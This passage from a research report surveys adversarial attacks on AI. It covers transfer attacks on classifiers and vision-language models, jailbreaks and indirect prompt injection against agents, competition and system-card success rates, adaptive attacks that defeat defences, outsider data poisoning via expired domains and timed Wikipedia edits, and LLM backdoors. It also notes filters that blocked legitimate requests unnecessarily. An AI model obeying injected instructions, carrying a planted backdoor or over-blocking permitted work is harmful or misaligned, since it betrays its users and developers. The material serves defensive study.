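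One experiment used a single public ResNet-50 as the surrogate and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels. Without transformations, the attack produced the chosen label on 14 other networks only 0.8% of the time. With them, it succeeded 83.0% of the time and took about 1.5 seconds per image on one graphics card. The attacker needs no data except the image to be altered, although the surrogate and many of the targets were trained on ImageNet.

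Liu and colleagues then tried five chosen labels, including "street sign" and "parachute", on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, altering 100 images for each label. The chosen label or a close equivalent appeared 69.6% of the time with one surrogate and 91.7% with several surrogates combined. The chosen label never appeared when they sent unaltered images to Baidu. These rates are far above those of 2022, but the scoring was more generous. A match counted at any confidence, and "sign" was accepted for "street sign".

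A later revision of the paper also covers vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. Liu and colleagues asked each model to describe an altered image and then choose the best match from six labels, including the correct one and the attacker's. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's label.

| Model | One surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
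| GLM-4V Flash | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.8% | 69.8% |
| Janus Pro 7B | 59.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 67.0% | 88.0% |

On unaltered images, Qwen3-VL picked the correct label 99% of the time and never picked the attacker's label. The results are notable because these models are very different from the surrogate, an ordinary classifier that cannot process text. The results don't show how current commercial models would fare, because Google has released several generations of Gemini since 1.5 Flash, and Janus Pro and Qwen3-VL 8B are small models with public weights. It is also easier to disrupt a choice among six options than an answer to an open question, where the model would have to produce the attacker's label unprompted.

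In Liu and colleagues' comparisons, access to the training images made little difference for an attacker who already had a good public surrogate. A rival method that refined its surrogate on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images before attacking did slightly worse than theirs on the commercial services (68.3% versus 69.6%) and slightly better on the vision-language models (61.4% versus 58.2%).

The attack from *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022), which refines its surrogate on 1.2 million images, made two adversarially trained networks output the chosen label 73.4% and 71.8% of the time, compared with 18.1% and 28.3% for the method of Liu and colleagues. But those networks had learned from the same dataset, so an outsider would need the developers' data, or something very close to it, to match this result.

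Against defended models, too, forcing a chosen label is harder than causing an error. Liu and colleagues tested their targeted examples on ten networks with various defences. On average, the examples produced the chosen label 46.1% of the time, but they caused some error on 69.7% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. On the network with the strongest adversarial training, the figures were 2.2% and 31.0%.

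## Tests of language models and agents by people with ordinary user access

People can attack a language model just by writing to it. An adversarial prompt is text that leads the model to give an answer or take an action that its developer meant to prevent. Using one counts as an adversarial attack because the attacker controls only the input. It requires no training data and, unlike most attacks on image classifiers, no mathematics.

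### From pixels to prompts

Parts of the original definition don't apply to text. There is no perturbation budget, because the attacker has no original input to stay close to and can write any prompt the system accepts.

Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks the developer's rules, because there is no correct label to check it against, as there is when an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In large tests a second language model often makes this judgment, and it can be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) checked their successful attacks by hand and warn that attackers can fool these automatic judges too.

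Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on predictive and generative models separately. Evasion appears only in the predictive list. The generative list instead includes prompt injection, as a category separate from data poisoning and model poisoning.

Following the gradient works much less well on text than on images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Nasr and colleagues describe a well-known gradient method from 2023 that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce 20 tokens (word fragments) of adversarial text. They report that experts working by trial and error routinely do better than such programs. With images, by contrast, simple programs broke defences far more effectively than any person could.

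### A user's prompt and a stranger's text

In a direct attack, the user types the adversarial prompt. People usually call the attack a jailbreak when it aims to get past the developer's safeguards. The attacker needs an account, or at least access to a page with a chat box, and sees every answer.

Indirect prompt injection involves a third party. Many language models now work as agents, using tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, which includes a stranger's message containing instructions meant for the agent. If the agent follows them, the stranger has used it against its user. NIST also calls this agent hijacking.

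The stranger doesn't need an account with the AI service, only an email address or the ability to post a product review or a comment on public code. (If a developer later scraped the same text into a training set, it could become a data poisoning attack.) But the stranger normally sees neither the user's conversation nor the agent's reply, which makes them similar to the no-box attacker in the image experiments.

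An outside attacker can often practice on the same commercial model the victim uses by opening an account, which helps a good deal because they don't have to build a surrogate model. The attacker still doesn't know the victim's tools, files and instructions.

### Two public competitions

The largest body of evidence comes from red-teaming competitions, in which organisers invite people to attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs a platform for these competitions and says that more than 23,000 people take part. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held there in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

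| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | direct and indirect | indirect only |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In 2025, participants attacked simulated agents running on models such as GPT-4.5, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to make the agents do things such as leak private information or take actions their rules prohibited. Participants repeatedly got every model to commit every kind of misbehaviour tested.

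Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The mix of goals doesn't explain this gap, because indirect attacks also did better within each category that had both kinds. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. This isn't a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods and targets. The paper's overall success rate is 12.7% per session, but dividing successes by attempts gives about 3.4%.

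The task in the later competition was harder. The agent had to take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user no sign of it in its final reply. This requirement partly serves the same purpose as the perturbation budget in attacks on images, which is to keep the victim from noticing the attack.

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Successes against each model kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit, even in the strongest models.

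Neither paper found that more capable models were reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues report only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

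Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks shows very little, because real attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adjusted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

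| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filters suspicious text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

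Earlier attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time and against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The base models included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures measure whether a defence can fail, but not how easily it fails. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and say they weren't studying how difficult the attacks were. The automated attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which an ordinary user wouldn't see.

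The human test is closer to ordinary access. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, with limited information about the systems they were attacking. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for an automated search. Any one participant's chance of success was presumably much lower.

### Transfer since 2023

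In 2023, Zou and others designed adversarial text using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that some of it also worked on commercial chatbots. This was a surrogate attack on language models, and it suggested that an outsider could do all the preparation on their own computer.

In more recent tests, an attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On more vulnerable models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

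They also released 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model. We can't use that set to estimate how often such attacks fail to transfer, because it contains only failures.

The best surrogate therefore now seems to be a well-defended commercial model, which requires an account rather than a download. The transfer rates are probably somewhat inflated, since participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model to another. Even so, attacks on robust models also transferred best in the 2025 competition. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, so an attack developed on one may work on its successor.

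Reusing other people's attacks takes little effort. The 2025 competition's organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks from it and ran them against 19 models, including two that hadn't taken part. After a single attempt, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Those models are now old, and Anthropic has stopped reporting results on this collection because its recent models resist almost all of the attacks.

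### What developers report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, uses 1,130 indirect attacks from a later round of the competition. The competition's organisers chose attacks that worked on many models and together covered 28 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
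| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may have had such safeguards. Any effect of this difference should have favoured the competitors.

By December 2026, Anthropic no longer had the best result. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan measured attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. How easy an attack is now depends mostly on which model the victim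 uses. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also does private work for AI developers.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to test its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that this system's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did best of the three in these tests and worst in Anthropic's table, so a single test is a poor basis for ranking models. But the gap between direct and indirect attacks resembles the one in the 2025 competition. An agent has to read emails and web pages to be useful, so it can't simply ignore text written by strangers.

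### How much repetition helps

If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time in an older Gray Swan test. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, nearly double the measured 20.0%.

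Success must therefore be concentrated in some scenarios, while others resist many attempts. An attacker who will settle for any victim can move on from the resistant ones, but one who wants to hijack a particular person's agent may never succeed, however long they try.

The 4.7% is also about nine times the rate for the same model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The competition counted every attempt, including participants' early failures, whereas the older test used attacks that had already worked against at least one target.

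### Safeguards in layers

Developers now add other safeguards to the model's own refusals. Some of Anthropic's products run probes, which inspect incoming text for injected instructions before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds a second check, which blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. The table compares two models with extended thinking on. The browser tests used auto mode, and the others used probes alone.

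| Setting | Model | Attempts that succeeded, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
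| Browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Browser, 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

For Opus 4.8 in a browser, the safeguards raised the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack from about three to more than a thousand. They barely helped in computer use, where the model operates a screen directly, though the models themselves have improved quickly in this setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

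None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.2% could have produced that result, and an attacker may make more than ten attempts.

Two layers multiply the attacker's difficulty only if they fail independently. In that case, an injection that gets past the model one time in 20 and past a filter one time in 20 should get past both one time in 400. Anthropic designed auto mode with this in mind, so that one layer checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. Nasr and colleagues are sceptical of stacked filters because an attacker can write a single text that gets past both the model and the filter, and their own attacks beat such combinations. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. An outsider who learns only that nothing happened will also find it much harder to tune an attack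 than their program did, because the program had access to the filter's scores.

Other layers of defense work even when the model obeys the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* lists sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted part of the computer, and limits on network access, which make it harder for the agent to send a user's files to an attacker. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does.

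Developers can also defend against direct attacks by restricting who uses a model. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the public version, Fable 5.2, filters catch high-risk requests about cybersecurity and most biology research, and an older model answers instead. Organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Such filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally robust safeguards, so many of the earlier blocks were presumably unnecessary. Vetting customers does not stop outsiders who attack by email, because they don't need an account.

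### Competitors and ordinary attackers

Competition participants, like ordinary users, can't see the model's weights or training data, but they are otherwise much better placed to attack it than a stranger who sends an email.

| | Participant in the later competition | Stranger sending an email |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the conversation before the injected text | yes | rarely |
| Knows exactly which action the agent should take | yes | has to guess or investigate |
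| Sees how the agent responds | yes | usually not |
| Can keep trying | yes, 585 attempts on average | yes, at the risk of detection |

Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. The competition didn't test attacks that continue over several turns, which might succeed more often. The organisers also turned off extended thinking for most models, which may have made some of them more vulnerable. When they reran attacks on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without thinking and 30% with it.

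The participants weren't typical either, since they volunteered, competed for money, and in some cases were very skilled. A few people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the families each had a single author. The largest family covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Most people would struggle to invent such an attack, but anyone who obtained a copy could use it with very few changes, so the organisers published only outlines.

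We also can't predict from the success rates how many agents a real injection would affect. If 10,000 agents read the same web page and each had an independent 0.2% chance of obeying the injection in it, about 20 would obey. But 0.2% is an average over many attacks and scenarios, so a particular page might fail against every agent that runs on one model, or succeed against most of them.

A newer kind of contest removes some of these differences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty, run by Gray Swan and sponsored by several AI developers, in which participants attack agents in the form companies deploy them, with the products' own safeguards in place. However, the large prizes will presumably attract the same experts.

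## Experiments on poisoning by outsiders

Text that a stranger posts for an AI agent to read may also end up in a training set, because developers collect much of their data from the public web. For years, most poisoning researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. More recent experiments measure what it costs an outsider to get data into a public dataset and how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model misbehave.

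### Choosing data for someone else's training run

The most precise poisoning attacks require the attacker to solve a nested optimization problem, choosing data by predicting what model the victim would get by training on it.

A small example shows why poisoning takes inside knowledge. Suppose a detector learns only the average of 99 sensor readings, which is 2, and an attacker who can add one reading wants to raise the average to 3. The 100 readings must then add up to 300, and the clean ones add up to 198, so the poisoned one must be 102. With 999 clean readings with the same average, it would have to be 1,002. An attacker who doesn't know the number of readings or their average can't calculate the right value.

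In a neural network, the trained weights w* take the place of the average. To improve a poisoned example x_p with label y_p, the attacker needs to know how a small change to it would alter w*. Calculus gives

$$\frac{dw^{*}}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_{w}\,\ell(x_p, y_p, w^{*})$$

where ℓ is the loss on the poisoned example and H holds the second derivatives, with respect to the weights, of the total loss over the whole training set. The last factor describes how the poisoned example pulls on the weights, and H⁻¹ accounts for the resistance of all the other examples. The attacker therefore needs both the weights and the training data. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so even attackers who know everything use approximations.

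Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that many published attacks assume the attacker knows the victim's training data and model parameters. Their own attacker knows neither and can only add examples, but has a separate dataset from the same source and enough computing power to train a similar model. One method they tested, flipping the labels of ordinary examples, avoids the nested optimization problem and needs only examples from the targeted subpopulation and control over their labels.

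Their attacks target a group of similar inputs, which for the road-sign classifier might be stop signs photographed at night. On CIFAR-10, 126 poisoned examples produced an error rate of 74% on one such group, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. Unlike an adversarial example, an attack like this could cause mistakes at signs the attacker has never visited, because the attacker doesn't have to alter anything after training.

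### Triggers and clean labels

Inserting a trigger, as in BadNets, also avoids the nested problem. The attacker doesn't need to predict the rest of training, because the trigger is a reliable clue that ordinary images lack. But BadNets, by Gu and others, is about attacks by companies that train models for customers, and such a company controls the entire dataset.

Jagielski and colleagues note that backdoor attacks and attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy often required the attacker to control 10% or 20% of the training data. For a dataset of 400 million images, 10% would be 40 million, far more than most outsiders could supply.

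Anyone who checks the poisoned images in BadNets can see that their labels are wrong. Researchers later avoided this problem with clean-label attacks, in which every label looks correct to a person. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry developed clean-label backdoor attacks. Shafahi and others developed clean-label attacks that use no trigger and make the model misclassify one chosen input.

### What partial knowledge costs

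Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, designed a clean-label attack called StingRay and measured how much its effectiveness drops when the attacker knows less. To get a malicious Android app past a detector, the attacker starts with harmless apps that resemble it and adds some of the malicious app's features, such as the permissions it requests, to each one. If the detector trains on these apps, it learns to associate those features with harmless software.

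The attack works only if whoever labels the altered apps still considers them harmless. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of these apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals VirusTotal rated harmless, it also rated 10,536 (89%) harmless.

For photographs, the attacker changes pixels slightly until the network's internal representation of a cat, for example, resembles its representation of a particular dog. The researchers adapted this step from a method for making adversarial examples, so the poisoner does much the same calculation as an adversarial attacker but must also get the altered photograph into the training set.

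The table shows how often StingRay worked when the attacker had full knowledge. The poisoned models kept at least 97% of their usual performance.

| Task | Poisoned examples used, on average | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 70% |
| Detecting Android malware | 77 | 50% |
| Predicting data breaches | 18 | 34% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 7 | 6% |

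The last attack did badly because the attacker could post tweets about a flaw but couldn't change its entry in the official databases. For data breaches, the success rate was 63% when the attacker could influence many features and 5% when they could influence only a few.

Suciu and colleagues then limited what the attacker knew. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features that the malware detector used, at most 12% of attacks succeeded. Hiding training examples from the attacker also weakened the attack on the malware detector, but the attack on photographs kept most of its success rate.

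They found a larger drop in success for an adversarial attack on handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 19% when the attacker had 80% of the victim's training images and filled in the rest from the same source. At face value, this means missing training data can hurt an adversarial attack more than a poisoning attack.

The two tests are not a fair comparison. They used different datasets, and part of the adversarial attack's drop presumably came from losing the victim's weights, since the attacker had to train a surrogate. The poisoner could also change much of the data used to update the network. The researchers updated a trained network with batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisoned, and kept the proportion that worked best. Suciu and colleagues attribute the much higher success of adversarial attacks in earlier work to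 how those attackers chose extra training images, which made the surrogate a closer match to the victim.

### Buying expired domains

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set, which none of these experiments shows. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images, because distributing the images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes from a list that is years old.

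An attacker can change the images at the web addresses in a dataset's list after the list is compiled and before someone downloads from it. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different images.

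In 2023, domains that held 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two widely used public datasets, cost no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these datasets by buying six expired domains for each of the ten they studied and recording the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only an error message. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already used the method, and found none.

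The buyer of a domain can't change the captions or add addresses to the list, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images was enough. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they picked 1,000 images that were on expired domains and had the label in their captions. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated photograph. They also paired another ten harmless photographs with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, to make an image generator's safety filter block the photographs.

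They then trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave the attacker's label to 60% of the photographs in the first group, and the filter blocked 90% of those in the second. Each photograph required 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The domains for all ten labels cost at most $1,000, or $100 per label. The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and 20 photographs.

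The people who maintain a dataset can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But checking hashes also rejects images that a website has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a developer who enforces the check may lose most of the data.

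Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these protections were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, including three that appeared after they first published their warning.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, though other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots rather than the live site. In 2022, Wikipedia made snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

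The program takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}})$$

Here t₀ is the start time of the new snapshot, which Wikipedia publishes, and the bracketed term is how long the program took to reach article i last time. If it took five hours to reach the article on stop signs, it will probably take about five hours again. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour on average, and that about 32% of corrections take longer than an hour.

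An attacker has to edit shortly before the snapshot, leaving editors too little time to undo the change. The researchers estimate that, with the best timing, malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles would get into the snapshot. For editions in other languages, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%.

Carlini and colleagues based these figures on the history of other people's edits and made none themselves. They assumed that the attacker tries each article once, and ignored the blocks that Wikipedia would quickly impose on anyone who vandalised thousands of articles. But someone who wants to poison a particular article can try again at every snapshot, and the experiment with LAION-400M suggests that an attack can succeed by poisoning a tiny share of a dataset.

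### How many documents a language model needs

Earlier research on poisoning language models usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

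Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning by fixing the number of poisoned documents and varying the size of the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be an efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. For each combination, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random starting points, for a total of 72 training runs.

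Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To measure this, they gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly worse.

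With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the largest model was trained on, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion for the smallest. 250 documents were enough to poison both, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

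Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contain the trigger. In the sensor example, every clean reading moves the average back towards 2, but a document without the trigger doesn't teach a language model what to write after it.

They got similar results when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Here the trigger was meant to make Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful questions that it would otherwise refuse. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n examples, the success rate S roughly followed

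$$S = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{\beta})}$$

If n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, its logarithm grows by a factor of 5/3, so 0.86 to the power β must shrink to 3/5 of its former value to keep S the same. That takes only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers found this formula with an automated search and warn that other formulas could fit about as well. In a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

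Fine-tuning data, however, is usually harder for outsiders to reach because it doesn't come straight from the public web. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker might infiltrate the group of contractors who write it, but note that few people have studied whether this is feasible.

### Whether the backdoor survives

Developers do a lot more training after the stage that those 72 runs covered. To test how this affects a backdoor, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training. In the Llama fine-tuning tests, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards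 cut the success rate to nearly zero.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse, the researchers trained their German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on the smaller model. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but they targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, so a developer who didn't know what to look for might do less well.

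Earlier results are mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and others found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but backdoors that produce harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and others found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they planted theirs after the first stage of training.

Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They also tested only three behaviours: producing gibberish, switching language and answering harmful requests. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in certain situations is more complicated to learn and might take more documents. The 250-document figure is therefore good evidence that large datasets don't dilute a simple backdoor, but it isn't an estimate of what it would take to corrupt a finished commercial product.

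### What the outsider cannot control

In these experiments, the researchers put every poisoned document into the training set themselves. Outsiders can only publish their text and hope that developers select it. If developers kept one page in ten, an attacker would need to publish 2,500 pages to get 250 into the training set. If each well-timed Wikipedia edit had a 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 in, and editors would very probably notice. Buying expired domains removes much of this uncertainty, because the lists of addresses are public, but it doesn't help against a developer who uses a private collection.

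Developers also filter the data they collect. A page that ends in hundreds of random tokens should be fairly easy to detect, while fluent but misleading text would be harder. Souly and colleagues recommend filtering as a defence but didn't measure how many of their documents a filter would catch.

The attacker also has to wait. A page has to stay online until someone downloads it, and the buyer of an expired domain has to keep paying for it. The developer may not train on the data for months, or may already have an older, clean copy, and the attacker can't control either.

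Finally, outsiders can't easily confirm that the attack worked. They can enter the trigger once the model is public, but if nothing happens, they won't know whether the developer never collected the pages, filtered them out, or removed the backdoor in later training. Testing on a surrogate model beforehand can be misleading. When Suciu and colleagues hid the edges of the photographs from the attacker, the attack appeared to succeed more than 84% of the time on the attacker's own model but did considerably worse on the victim's.

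### One web page, used in two ways

An outsider who puts up a web page about a car accessory could include a trigger phrase and the text that should follow it, then wait for a developer to train on the page. They could instead include instructions for any AI agent that reads the page today, which is indirect prompt injection. The table compares the two attacks on access, knowledge, cost and reliability.

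| | As training data | As text an agent reads today |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Publish the page; a developer has to collect it and keep it | Publish the page; somebody's agent has to open it |
| Knowledge | Where developers get their data, and when | What the agent can do and what its user is likely to ask |
| Cost | About 250 pages for a simple backdoor, and a wait of months or longer | One page, and practice on an ordinary account |
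| Reliability | High straight after the first stage of training, but possibly near zero by release | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, depending on the model |

Planting a web page to poison a model's training data takes almost the same access as planting one to attack a trained model. Neither attacker has to break into anything or see the training data, and both depend on someone else fetching the page. The usual argument that adversarial attacks are easier because they don't touch the training data is therefore much weaker for models trained on the open web. It still holds for a company that trains only on its own records.

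Whether it takes more knowledge to poison a dataset or to hijack an agent depends on the target. Many public datasets list their sources, so a poisoner may know exactly which pages a developer will download. Someone who wants to hijack a particular person's agent has to guess what that person will ask it to do. But an attacker who doesn't care whose agent they hijack can write instructions that suit a common task, such as comparing products.

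The clearest difference is in how much time the attacks take. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 8.5% would mean about 12 attempts per success, and 0.5% would mean 200. An attacker with an account can make that many attempts in a few days and learn from each reply, whereas a poisoner gets one result per training run, and someone else decides when the run starts.

The reliability figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is more reliable. An injection affects only the agents that open the page, and some of them will ignore it. A backdoor that survives the rest of training is present in every copy of the model and works whenever the trigger appears. Deleting the page stops the injection immediately but doesn't remove the backdoor from a model already trained on it.

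## Backdoors planted in the model itself

An attacker who can change a model's weights can plant a backdoor without adding anything to its training data. For example, they can alter a trained road-sign classifier so that it misreads any sign with a yellow square on it, then give the altered copy to someone who will use it. Researchers have done this to several kinds of model without the original training data, and in one case with no data at all. Their results are the strongest counterexample to the idea that backdoors depend on access to the training set.

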